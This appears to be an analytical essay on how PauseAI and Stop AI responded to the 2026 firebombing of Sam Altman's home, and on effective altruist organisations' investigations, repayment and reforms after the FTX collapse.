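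By 12 April, some commentators were calling Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", and PauseAI had to respond. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, and wished Altman and his family safety. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. He had held no role, joined no campaign, attended no event and received no support. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI banned him after the attack.

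The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears* (2026) quotes a message he posted in early December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator told him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*, PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he was still posting on the server in the weeks before the attack.

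PauseAI also disclosed that a moderator had begun deleting his messages, a standard step when it bans someone, but had stopped once the organisation realised that investigators might want them. Deleting a suspect's messages looks bad, and an organisation that cared only about its image might have left this out. However, PauseAI did not say how many messages were deleted or publish the rest, so outsiders mostly have to trust its description of them.

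Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*) that her group was being "really smeared" and had no reason to think the suspect "had much to do with us". She pointed out that her organisation planned its work in other channels. That separates the suspect from PauseAI US, but it does not settle whether he had ties to PauseAI as a whole, because the server belonged to the international organisation.

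### What counts as membership

Garry Tan, who heads the start-up investor Y Combinator, called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* and described the attack as the predictable endpoint of an ideology. The Decoder called Moreno-Gama a likely "follower". PauseAI told CNN that he was not a formal member. None of them disputes that he joined the server, so they disagree mainly about what to call someone with that connection.

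The connection was weak, since he had posted only 34 messages in two years, or about one every three weeks. PauseAI had not employed him, taken his money or held him up as an example, whereas effective altruist organisations had done all three with Bankman-Fried. PauseAI also did not need to invent a rule to distance itself from him, because anyone could join the server and he had never been involved beyond it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and criticised some of PauseAI's rhetoric, agreed in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that a group is not responsible for everyone who posts on its public server.

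Still, Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding", which implies that joining the server was the first step. A campaign that recruits through a chat server has some responsibility for what happens there, though far less than for the conduct of its own volunteers. By that standard, PauseAI's moderators did reasonably well. Someone urging people to sign a petition could have written the December message, and police could hardly have acted on it.

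The suspect had made more alarming comments elsewhere. In an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, he talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare. He also visited the online forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices. Stop AI said that several months before the attack, he introduced himself there and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Moderators told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again.

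Both groups enforced their rules, but each saw only part of what Moreno-Gama was writing, and neither described sharing information with the other. A ban on violent talk protects a forum and its other users, and may persuade some people that violence is unacceptable. It can also lead a person who has already made up his mind to keep quiet, as Moreno-Gama did on Stop AI's forum.

Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), he said it was wrong to blame the AI safety community, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as permission for extreme acts, so preventing radicalisation has to be "an active, ongoing effort". PauseAI disclosed more than effective altruist leaders had in the days after FTX failed,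 but it announced no change of practice, promising only to "continue" condemning violence and moderating its spaces.

### Stop AI's own co-founder

Stop AI had faced a harder case five months earlier. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, founded the group in 2024. Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law through civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. She enforced that rule before anyone had accused either man of violence, and lost two committed activists as a result. Her decision is better evidence that PauseAI took the rule seriously than a condemnation issued after an attack.

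In November 2025, according to Goldman, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in May 2026. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco and "murder people", and OpenAI told employees to shelter in place. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) reports that callers also said he had threatened to buy high-powered weapons.

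Stop AI could not deny its connection to Kirchner, its co-founder, so it cut ties with him. When reporters turned to the group again after the attack on Altman's home, it said on X that it had removed both founders in 2025. According to Duffy, the group said it did so because they had made "provocative statements regarding violence". Kirchner had suggested abandoning nonviolence, which he could hardly have done unless the group already professed it, so Stop AI did not make up the rule to expel him.

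In the same post, Stop AI said that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that its "current leadership" was deeply committed to nonviolence. The word "current" implies that an earlier leader may not have been. If Kirchner assaulted a colleague, the first claim is true only of the group's policy. Stop AI could have said that one of its founders had turned against its principles. That would have been more accurate and no more damaging, since newspapers had already reported his disappearance.

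Kirchner's case also makes PauseAI's denials less reassuring. He moved from PauseAI to a more confrontational group he had helped found, and then allegedly threatened murder. Moreno-Gama visited the forums of both groups. Neither organisation planned this, but people who share a fear can move between groups that have no formal connection.

### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that Elmore had never advocated violence but was "raising the stakes about doom". She argued that when prominent people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone turns to extreme action, and that young, anxious followers are especially vulnerable. Her charge is that the campaigners should have foreseen the danger, so they could not rebut it by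 showing that they had never told anyone to attack Altman.

Others blamed the campaigners more directly. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the rhetoric of "the pause/stop crowd" was out of control and had always had the potential to cause violence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told "the doomers" to look seriously at "what they have helped incite".

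Moreno-Gama's writings support Weiss-Blatt's account of his motive. The document that police found concerns extinction, not jobs or electricity bills. "A Eulogy for Man", an essay in a newsletter under his name, compares AI to an advanced civilisation that conquers a weaker one. It praises "the Warrior", who is willing to kill for his ideas, and asks readers to follow that spirit. According to Weiss-Blatt, Moreno-Gama called himself "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

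Showing that campaigners caused the attack is harder. Moreno-Gama may have gone to PauseAI's server because he was already afraid, and Mowshowitz points out that nobody knows how much the group influenced him and how much his existing views drew him there. If his lawyer is right, he was also psychotic, and a psychotic person can build a plan around almost any frightening idea. But an idea may still determine whom an ill person attacks, even if it would never move a healthy person to violence.

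Violence over AI does not depend on fear of extinction either. Four days before the firebombing, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, divides the grievances that may lead to political violence over AI into those about the economic order, state and institutional power, and people's social and personal lives. Some of those who cheered online for the attack on Altman's home had similar complaints. One Reddit user predicted more attacks if the push to turn human life into a commodity continued. If AI safety campaigners were quieter, these grievances would remain, but attacks like the one on Altman's home might be less likely.

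The word "lone" is also disputed. PauseAI objected to critics who associated peaceful advocacy with "the actions of a lone individual". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told The Straits Times that "lone wolves" was inaccurate for such attackers because they belong to "some sort of digital ecosystem". But he warned Goldman against conflating violent extremists with people who want regulation or a pause, and said that ignoring the second group could breed resentment and push some people towards violence. He said the Luddites, English textile workers of the early 19th century, started breaking machines after nobody listened to them.

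The Stanford sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that it was "not unusual" for a movement to produce a "radical flank", a fringe that uses more extreme methods than the rest. He said a violent fringe can make a movement's moderates more credible, and he thought the campaign against AI was gaining leverage even as people condemned its radicals. If he is right, PauseAI may benefit from an attack it sincerely opposed. This makes it awkward for PauseAI to argue, as it did, that without organised, peaceful movements more desperate individuals would act alone. The claim is plausible, but from an interested party just after a firebombing, it can sound like a warning to listen or face worse. Mowshowitz thought this kind of talk risked inflaming the situation for little gain.

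PauseAI said that using the attack to portray the whole movement as extremist was "as opportunistic as it is wrong". Other defenders noted that AI executives, including Altman, had also issued dire warnings. A frightened young man could have learned from Altman himself that AI might destroy humanity. This weakens the case for blaming campaigners alone, but does not show that such warnings are harmless. Altman at first connected the attack with a critical magazine profile of him, which he called "incendiary". He later withdrew the word and urged everyone to tone down the rhetoric.

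OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that spreading such ideas had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI on making models reflect human values, replied on X that the violence was terrible and that a few bad actors might have encouraged it. But he thought it harmful to lump all critics together as "doomers" and suggest they should not voice their concerns. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe withdrew his interpretation of them, writing that Lehane had acknowledged legitimate reasons to question AI, but he did not withdraw his defence of the critics.

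### Condemning the attack without softening the warning

People at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, condemned violence and kept predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, had made that argument in their recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the attack, Soares rejected the charge that talking about extinction incites violence, writing, "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

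Yudkowsky made the longer argument three days after the attack, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He still held that superhuman AI threatens everyone's life and that only a global treaty restricting the specialised hardware behind advanced AI can stop it. He argued that lawless violence could not work, because stopping one company, researcher or country's data centre would leave the others free to continue. He also distinguished the force used to enforce a law from other violence. Critics had long called him inconsistent on this point, because in a 2023 article for *Time* he had wanted governments to be willing to bomb data centres that broke an international ban. Under a treaty, he argued, everyone would know in advance what was forbidden and who would enforce it. A company could therefore stay safe by complying, whereas Altman had no such way to protect himself from a stranger with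 a firebomb.

Simple arithmetic also supports Soares's reply. The expected effect of an attack is the change it makes in the chance that humanity survives, multiplied by the value of survival. Valuing survival more highly magnifies the effect but cannot turn a negative into a positive. If killing an executive leads his company to replace him and governments to stop listening to campaigners, the chance of survival falls, and the attack looks worse the more someone cares about extinction. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a forum post from before the attack, predicted such effects, including laboratories closing ranks and news reports about crime displacing coverage of the risks.

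The argument that violence would fail, like Hubinger's case against fraud, depends on an estimate that a reader can dispute. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that successful violent groups intimidate people out of criticising them, and that researchers avoid publishing evidence that violence works. Another asked whether Hamas's violence had brought Palestinian independence any closer. In an older LessWrong thread, *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, someone asked when violence could be justified if not to prevent human extinction. The reply that it would fail may not persuade someone in Moreno-Gama's state of mind, who may be certain that his own attack will succeed.

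Mowshowitz wrote that violence was ineffective and "would be immoral even if it were effective". He thought people stressed its ineffectiveness only because nearly everyone already accepts that it is immoral. That may be true of his readers, but the people who most need to hear that violence is wrong are those who are unsure of it.

He also argued that campaigners could still say everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI, provided they believe it, because that is a claim about cause and effect. He wanted people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the laboratories had brought violence on themselves. His distinction fits "A Eulogy for Man", which blames the danger on "a few insecure men at the top" before praising the man who kills for his ideas. But avoiding such language would not keep everyone safe, since a reader who accepts the prediction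 can still decide that the developers are to blame.

Mowshowitz collected posts on X in which some of his opponents argued that anyone who really expected extinction would use violence, so campaigners who condemned it must be cowards or frauds. Krishnan and Ball objected instead that the warnings were dangerous because people might believe them. Campaigners could satisfy both groups only by giving up the prediction of extinction, and neither MIRI nor PauseAI did so.

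## Investigations and reforms after FTX

PauseAI had so few dealings with Moreno-Gama that it could describe them in a few paragraphs, but effective altruist organisations had dealt with Bankman-Fried for ten years. Their leaders condemned him in November 2022, before anyone had reviewed that history. Over the next eighteen months, a law firm and a government regulator both investigated Effective Ventures (EV), the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Neither found that anyone there had known of the fraud. But many members of the movement also wanted to know what their leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty and why they had kept praising him.

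### What his colleagues reported in 2018

Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research in the autumn of 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been CEA's chief executive. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023), his fellow managers soon distrusted him. A former engineer said the firm did not know how much money it had. One person who later raised the alarm said Bankman-Fried took "dangerous and egregious shortcuts" and often hid them.

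In April 2018, four Alameda executives called Sam Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley and offered to buy him out if he resigned. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting figures and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused, so all four left, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees.

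Four people familiar with the conversations told TIME that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried before and after that meeting. They said Mac Aulay had questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty, his relationships with subordinates, and his decision to take sole control of a company he had promised to share. At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. In an email that TIME saw, a senior effective altruist wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

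CEA's trustees considered allegations of unethical practices at Alameda in 2018 and took no action, according to an unnamed person with knowledge of the discussions cited in Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). Bankman-Fried was then on the board of CEA's American subsidiary and stayed until 2019.

The evidence for this is uneven. The executives wrote their document a year before FTX existed, so hindsight cannot have influenced it, but it shows only what they believed, not what they told MacAskill. TIME's account of the conversations relied on emails and people's memories, and most of its sources asked to remain anonymous. Naia Bouscal, the engineer, spoke on the record, but she was a close friend of Mac Aulay and had once dated her. Another source said that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at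 CEA. That may explain why they discounted her warnings, though she was not the only person giving them.

Nobody warned of a specific crime. The early employees told TIME that they had no "smoking gun" and had not foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the walkout, so it would be unfair to blame MacAskill for failing to detect a theft that had not begun when people warned him.

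MacAskill had less excuse for recommending Bankman-Fried to other people. In 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him and offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

Effective altruists later argued about how seriously leaders should have taken the warnings. One forum member thought rumours were a poor way to detect fraud, so finding out who had heard which rumour would teach the movement little. Another objected that first-hand accounts of a colleague's dishonesty are not rumours in the usual sense. The objection is right about what Alameda's managers could report in 2018, but it doesn't settle how much weight their complaints still deserved four years later.

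### MacAskill's version

MacAskill gave his own account in April 2024 on Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, in the episode *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?* He said he had not been involved in the dispute at Alameda or taken sides. He recalled that the people who left had called Bankman-Fried reckless and uninterested in management. He said it had all seemed messy and he had expected the firm to fall apart.

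Alameda and FTX thrived, and leading venture capital firms invested. MacAskill said he was still in touch with people who had left Alameda, and that they generally thought they had misjudged Bankman-Fried or that he had matured. He said one of them kept most of his life savings on FTX. If MacAskill remembers this correctly, it is good evidence that the warnings had faded, since that person would be unlikely to leave his savings with someone he believed was a crook.

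Parts of MacAskill's account conflict with TIME's. Bouscal had told the magazine that MacAskill "basically threatened" Mac Aulay on a phone call in late 2018. MacAskill told Greenberg that he had contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation was heated but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. MacAskill remembered the call as being about a different matter. He also said that he and Bankman-Fried had never "hung out as friends", but his invitation to a 2022 dinner for his book called the host "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried". People often call a generous donor a friend, so this proves little, but it makes the relationship sound closer than he later described.

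In July 2024 an anonymous member compared the two accounts in *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*. MacAskill had described complaints about Bankman-Fried's competence as a manager, while TIME's sources said they had complained about his ethics. MacAskill said he heard of the dispute only afterwards, while the sources said people warned him in the weeks before the confrontation. The writer thought MacAskill's statements were probably true but would be misleading if he had also heard the ethical complaints. To the writer's knowledge, MacAskill had not denied hearing them.

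The anonymous writer also pointed to a later warning, reported by The New Yorker. In July 2022, four months before FTX failed, somebody told a private Slack group of effective altruist leaders that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The sender called Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement "a major PR vulnerability". A participant said the message got little response but would have been hard to miss. MacAskill did not recall seeing it. The writer complained that, two years later, no leader had said anything publicly about the message except to deny having seen it.

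This warning is more damaging than the ones from 2018 because it was recent and mentioned a criminal investigation. But it was second-hand, and the sender seems to have been thinking mainly about publicity. Only the people in the group could say whether anyone then asked what the investigation was about.

### The law firm's investigation

When TIME asked MacAskill and Beckstead about the warnings, both declined to answer because EV had commissioned an independent investigation. MacAskill wrote that he hoped to respond more fully once he had the results. Karnofsky did not reply to the magazine's questions.

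EV hired the American law firm Mintz soon after FTX collapsed. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that later prosecuted Bankman-Fried. His team interviewed dozens of witnesses, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023.

Zachary Robinson, who had become chief executive of EV's American charity that January, announced the result on 13 December. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (Robinson 2023) states in one sentence that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV, including its trustees and the leaders of its projects, was aware of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023) confirmed this on the EA Forum the next day, adding that the three colleagues who had pleaded guilty testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew.

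The finding is credible, since the trial testimony supports it and Halperin was well qualified to look for fraud. But it mostly addressed an accusation that critics had not made. TIME had written that nobody accused the movement's leaders of crimes, and Robinson himself acknowledged that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern". EV published nothing about the warnings, the decision to praise Bankman-Fried, or what checks anyone made before taking his money.

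Robinson said EV withheld the rest because witnesses had not agreed to let it publish what they said in confidence, and because publication might waive legal privilege, the right to keep communications with one's lawyers out of court.

Ten months later, Robinson (2024) explained in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* what EV had wanted from Mintz. EV's leaders wanted to prepare for legal action, show the British charity regulator that they were dealing with the problem, and find out whether anyone had acted in a way that should affect "whether or not they should be in influential positions". That last purpose would cover the warnings, but EV has not published its conclusions. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said he had seen documents in which CEA employees described the investigation as unhelpful for reflection and reform.

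MacAskill and Beckstead had declined to comment on some matters and told people to wait for the investigation. People who did so learned nothing about those matters from the investigation.

### Seventeen months of silence

After his November 2022 statements, MacAskill said almost nothing publicly about FTX until April 2024. He explained the delay in a comment on *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024). He had drafted a blog post soon after the collapse, but his own lawyers opposed publishing it. His advisers expected things to be clearer by January, then kept pushing that date back.

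By March 2023 he felt ready to speak and had written another post, but Mintz had started work by then and strongly objected. The lawyers feared that his statements would influence what other witnesses told them. He recalled them saying that his draft was "right on the line" at which they would consider resigning. EV wanted to follow Mintz's advice but could not share its own legal advice with him, so he found it hard to judge for himself. In April 2024 he was still unsure what the right decision would have been, though he regretted badly underestimating how long it would all take.

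EV also restricted the rest of its staff and board members, who needed central approval for any public statement about FTX in November and December 2022. In February 2023 EV narrowed the rule to statements about its relationship with FTX and its own legal structure, which still covered most of what people wanted to know. About a dozen projects shared EV's legal identity, including a magazine and a research centre on AI governance, so a careless remark by one person could have exposed all of them to a lawsuit.

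Robinson wrote that his colleagues had been fairly confident the rule was too strict. When they pressed the lawyers, they often found the advice too broad, but they were too busy to rewrite the policy. He thought the silence had "seriously worsened community sense-making" and contributed to a loss of trust in leaders. He was still unsure whether staying silent had been a mistake, because it may have protected people from undeserved lawsuits.

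Charities that had received FTX's money faced a real legal risk. FTX's customers were still reaching settlements with its associates in May 2026, when the law firm Fenwick & West agreed to pay them $54 million and an accounting firm almost $11.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fenwick & West to Pay $54 Million in FTX Collapse Settlement* (2026). A charity that received FTX's money is in a different position from a company the customers accuse of helping to cause their losses, but it can still spend a great deal defending itself against a claim that fails.

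In the comments on MacAskill's post, a member called Jason suggested that EV was in less danger from criminal investigators than from a lawsuit that would force it to hand over embarrassing documents. He thought investigators were unlikely to learn much from effective altruists, because FTX insiders were already cooperating with them. He did not assume misconduct, since he thought any organisation that had made a bad error would probably have such documents. If he is right, "legal risk" was partly a risk to EV's reputation, and a policy adopted on lawyers' advice could also protect that reputation.

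Another commenter, Denis, defended the silence on those grounds. Drawing on 20 years in a multinational company, he argued that effective altruists should present themselves as Bankman-Fried's victims. If they admitted they should have done better, he wrote, the public would conclude that they and Bankman-Fried were "one and the same". He made an exception for anyone in an effective altruist organisation who had really contributed to the fraud.

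Jason replied that outsiders would not believe the movement was innocent just because its members kept saying so. He also pointed out that a company managing a scandal normally removes everyone close to it, guilty or not, and that effective altruists had not done this to MacAskill or Beckstead. In his view, they could not reject that practice as unfair and untruthful and then refuse a truthful investigation because companies don't usually hold one.

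Denis's advice is the plainest statement of the reputation-management approach that any effective altruist offered after FTX, but it came from one commenter and is not evidence of what EV's leaders were thinking. Lawyers' caution can explain the silence until December 2023. It explains less well why MacAskill left things unclear when he did speak, although he said the subject still felt like a minefield and he did not want to force other people to discuss it.

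### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into EV's British charity on 19 December 2022. The trustees had reported themselves a month earlier. The Commission examined whether they had protected the charity's assets, how they ran it, and how they handled conflicts of interest with its funders.

The Charity Commission published its findings on 22 May 2024. According to its *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the trustees acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 the charity had received from FTX, and excluded Beckstead and MacAskill, the two trustees with ties to FTX, from decisions about it. The Commission found no evidence that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

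It was more critical of how EV had operated before November 2022. Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and MacAskill advised its Future Fund, so it was sometimes unclear whether they were acting for the charity or for its donor. Until October 2022 EV did not ask new trustees to declare possible conflicts of interest, and it provided no formal training on them. It had financial policies but did not follow them, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

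In its announcement, Effective Ventures (2024) said it was pleased that the Commission had "found no wrongdoing" and quoted the Commission's conclusion that the trustees "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity". "These things" were weaknesses in the charity's governance, which the Commission mentioned in the first half of the same sentence.

The inquiry is good evidence that EV's trustees behaved properly after FTX failed. The Commission was independent, had legal powers to demand documents, and published criticism as well as praise. But it asked whether the trustees protected the charity, and did not report on whether effective altruist leaders had ignored warnings about a donor's character.

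### Repayment, new boards and new rules

EV's two charities paid $26,786,503 to the FTX bankruptcy estate, equal to all they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Commission put the British charity's share at about $4.25 million, leaving about $22.54 million for the American one. Robinson wrote that the money had come either from FTX or from donors who knew of and approved its use, so EV's projects could assure new donors that their gifts would not go towards the settlement.

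EV had little choice but to repay the money, since the estate could have sued for it. The repayment covered only 2022. Bankman-Fried had been an important donor years earlier, when he was earning an honest salary at Jane Street. The anonymous writer calculated that he had given at least a tenth of all the money 80,000 Hours had raised by 2017. There was no reason to return those gifts, but the writer thought 80,000 Hours should have mentioned them when it discussed its mistakes over FTX.

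EV appointed chief executives for both charities, whose boards had previously made the decisions, and by October 2024 every member of both boards had left. The British board had become very small for this kind of crisis. Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from it in February 2023 over sexual misconduct unrelated to FTX, which left four trustees, two of whom could not take part in decisions about FTX.

Replacing the board does not show that the old members were held responsible for anything. Robinson said some people left because they could contribute little while they had to stay out of FTX business, and others because they were exhausted, faced a misconduct claim or disagreed with EV's leaders. He had earlier presented the changes as reform in the Washington Post, writing that CEA had replaced "leadership on the board and the staff". Habryka replied that he had asked repeatedly and knew of no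 staff member who had lost a job over FTX. He said many had quit, but he did not think any of them would otherwise have been dismissed.

EV also now checks the background of anyone who gives, or seems likely to give, more than $50,000, and considers judgements of character even without evidence of a crime. It keeps a list of people whose money it will not accept, and Robinson reported that at least one project had decided not to approach a possible donor as a result. Board members must declare their interests, and EV asks them to disclose any conflict whenever they vote. Projects also face stricter controls on spending, because in 2022 some spent money that FTX had promised but not yet paid, which Robinson called embarrassing.

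Robinson doubted that EV's new donor rule would have uncovered Bankman-Fried's fraud, because he thought that would have taken an expert audit. The commercial database EV uses relies on existing legal cases and published reports, and Bankman-Fried had no criminal record in 2021. Asking people who had quit Alameda about his character might have worked better, but EV would have had to take their answers seriously.

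CEA had announced an earlier donor policy after US prosecutors charged Ben Delo, a CEA donor and co-founder of another cryptocurrency exchange, with failing to prevent money laundering. It said it was devising a policy for vetting all its donors and had hired an outside firm to research anyone giving more than $20,000 a year. Robinson wrote that EV had a policy on donors before November 2022, but he could not tell how much effort had gone into applying it. Effective altruists therefore had reason to want proof that the next policy would be applied.

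They will have to look for that proof in many places. In late 2023 EV's boards decided to turn CEA, 80,000 Hours and the other projects into independent organisations, which Robinson expected to take up to two years. Separate charities cannot draw one another into lawsuits, and each can have a board focused on its work. But closing EV removes the organisation that commissioned the Mintz investigation and made many of the decisions that members wanted explained.

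### The demand for a post-mortem

In November 2023 Julia Wise, Ozzie Gooen and Sam Donald published a list of possible reforms to effective altruism. They wrote that they would like to see a comprehensive investigation of the movement's connections with FTX but could not carry it out themselves.

Calls for an outside investigation grew the following April, when Rebecca Kagan explained why she had resigned from the board of EV's American charity in 2023. The board had three members in January of that year, and because Beckstead could not vote on FTX, only Kagan and one other member could. She wrote that she had left because of "significant disagreements" with the board and the movement's leaders over their conduct before and after the crisis. She said some leaders had ignored warning signs and promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, then "were uninterested in reforms or investigations". She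 supported repaying the money and breaking up EV, but also wanted an outside investigation with public results.

Kagan had seen the response from the inside, and nothing suggests that she gained from criticising it. She did not say which colleagues she meant or what they had refused to do, explaining that a fuller account would have serious downsides for her. Her statement is therefore strong evidence that EV's board disagreed about accountability, but it does not show who was right.

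That month, Rob Bensinger, a rationalist who had discussed the matter with Kagan, asked in *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?* (Bensinger, 2024) whether anyone in the world was being paid to find out if effective altruists had "screwed up". CEA staff confirmed to him that nobody was. He corrected the post as people wrote to him. He had called EV's investigation purely legal, but now thought it had probably been somewhat broader. He had also written that Wise was calling for an inquiry, when she felt she had only listed it as a possibility.

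He was wary of effective altruists "performatively self-flagellating" and accepting more blame than they deserved, when people with a direct financial interest in spotting the fraud had missed it. He wanted to know what had happened, including whether more people could have heard about the walkout at Alameda. His warning is useful because a vague confession can protect a movement's reputation as effectively as a denial, since nobody has to explain a particular decision if everyone is a little to blame.

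### Why nobody did it

Bensinger also relayed the account of an unnamed effective altruist involved in the early response, who said that leaders' reluctance had little to do with protecting anyone's reputation. According to this person, lawyers were telling people not to talk, old promises of confidentiality covered some of the meetings, and a court might demand the investigators' notes. The people who might have organised an inquiry were exhausted. Many leaders also thought they already knew what had happened and found it rather boring, so they saw little reason to struggle for months to learn it again.

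A CEA employee added that publishing a frank list of mistakes was risky because the Charity Commission might still take drastic action against EV. The Commission closed its inquiry five weeks later, so that reason no longer applied. A commenter estimated that a proper investigation would need about 100 interviews and a year of somebody's time. The commenter guessed that "no one thinks it's their job", and that whoever took it on would have to speak for the whole movement while criticising powerful people in it.

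Habryka thought reputation played a larger part. He thought leaders would have welcomed an excellent investigation but feared that a mediocre one would embarrass them, so they set a standard that nobody could meet. Gooen guessed that the few people at the top would have been investigating one another, and that they controlled the money and did not much need the wider community's trust.

The practical explanations are convincing for the winter of 2022, when EV faced possible ruin and its staff were working through weekends, but they become weaker with each month after that. The explanation that the facts were boring is the least persuasive, because the people who found them boring already knew them.

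In a July 2024 post, the anonymous writer tried to do part of the work from public sources, and complained that no leader or organisation had plainly set out Bankman-Fried's ties to the movement. MacAskill had mentioned Bankman-Fried's seat on CEA's board in a footnote, but the writer had seen no leader acknowledge since the collapse that Bankman-Fried had also briefly been CEA's director of development. The writer thought it "incredibly unlikely" that any leader knew about the fraud or should have anticipated it. The writer also thought that Open Philanthropy, as another funder, had less reason to act on the warnings than CEA, where Bankman-Fried had been a board member, or 80,000 Hours, which had promoted him. A commenter on *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF and FTX* asked leaders who thought the matter closed to argue for that openly.

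### Robinson's case against a public inquiry

Robinson did so in October 2024. By then he ran both CEA and EV's American charity, two of the organisations an inquiry would have examined. But he had joined EV only after FTX failed, so he had no earlier dealings of his own to defend.

He thought an inquiry could restore trust by finding out who had known what, or improve the movement by finding out which habits and systems had failed, but that it would probably do neither. Courts and journalists had already published a great deal, so investigators would need private information to learn anything new. People would give it only in return for anonymity and vague reporting, and readers would not trust a vague report. Investigators from within the movement would not seem independent, and he doubted that outsiders would understand it well enough to satisfy its members, whose standards of evidence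 he called "unusually high". Mintz and related legal work had already cost more than $750,000. EV was not planning any further investigations, and he was not convinced that CEA should spend money on one.

Robinson overstates the conflict between confidentiality and publicity, though the conflict is real. Bensinger had already suggested that investigators could publish the broad course of events and keep sensitive details private. Robinson did something similar in the same post when he described EV's failures in handling money, conflicts of interest and communication without naming informants or, presumably, waiving privilege. He limited the post to institutional reforms, leaving out the warnings about Bankman-Fried and the wider cultural lessons of FTX.

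His doubts about outsiders are even less convincing. Reporters at TIME, Semafor and The New Yorker had publicized the warnings while EV's staff were under orders not to discuss FTX freely. An outside investigator might have misunderstood some of the movement's customs, but could have asked CEA's former trustees what they discussed in 2018.

Robinson also worried that publicising every error of judgement would make leaders too cautious. He thought people should answer publicly for knowing about or helping with fraud, and had seen no evidence of that beyond Bankman-Fried and his inner circle. This is the same standard Mintz had used. Someone who privately doubted a donor's honesty but publicly vouched for him has done nothing criminal, but the people who trusted that recommendation have good reason to want an explanation.

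### The four parts of accountability

| Part | What people did | What remained undone in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing what their own side did | EV paid Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX; the Charity Commission examined the British charity | EV planned no inquiry into how leaders handled the warnings, or why they kept promoting Bankman-Fried |
| Saying so publicly | EV published Mintz's main finding; the Commission published its report; MacAskill gave interviews; Robinson described EV's institutional mistakes | EV withheld the rest of Mintz's findings; nobody had explained the response to the July 2022 warning or reconciled MacAskill's account with TIME's |
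| Bearing a cost | EV repaid $26.8 million; both boards turned over completely; MacAskill and Beckstead left the British board | EV faced possible legal claims for the money anyway; Habryka knew of nobody dismissed over FTX |
| Changing practice | EV tightened its rules on donors, conflicts of interest, spending and whistleblowing, and began to close | Robinson doubted that the donor checks would have uncovered the fraud; Habryka saw little work on a better way to share warnings |

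## Giving up the effective altruist label

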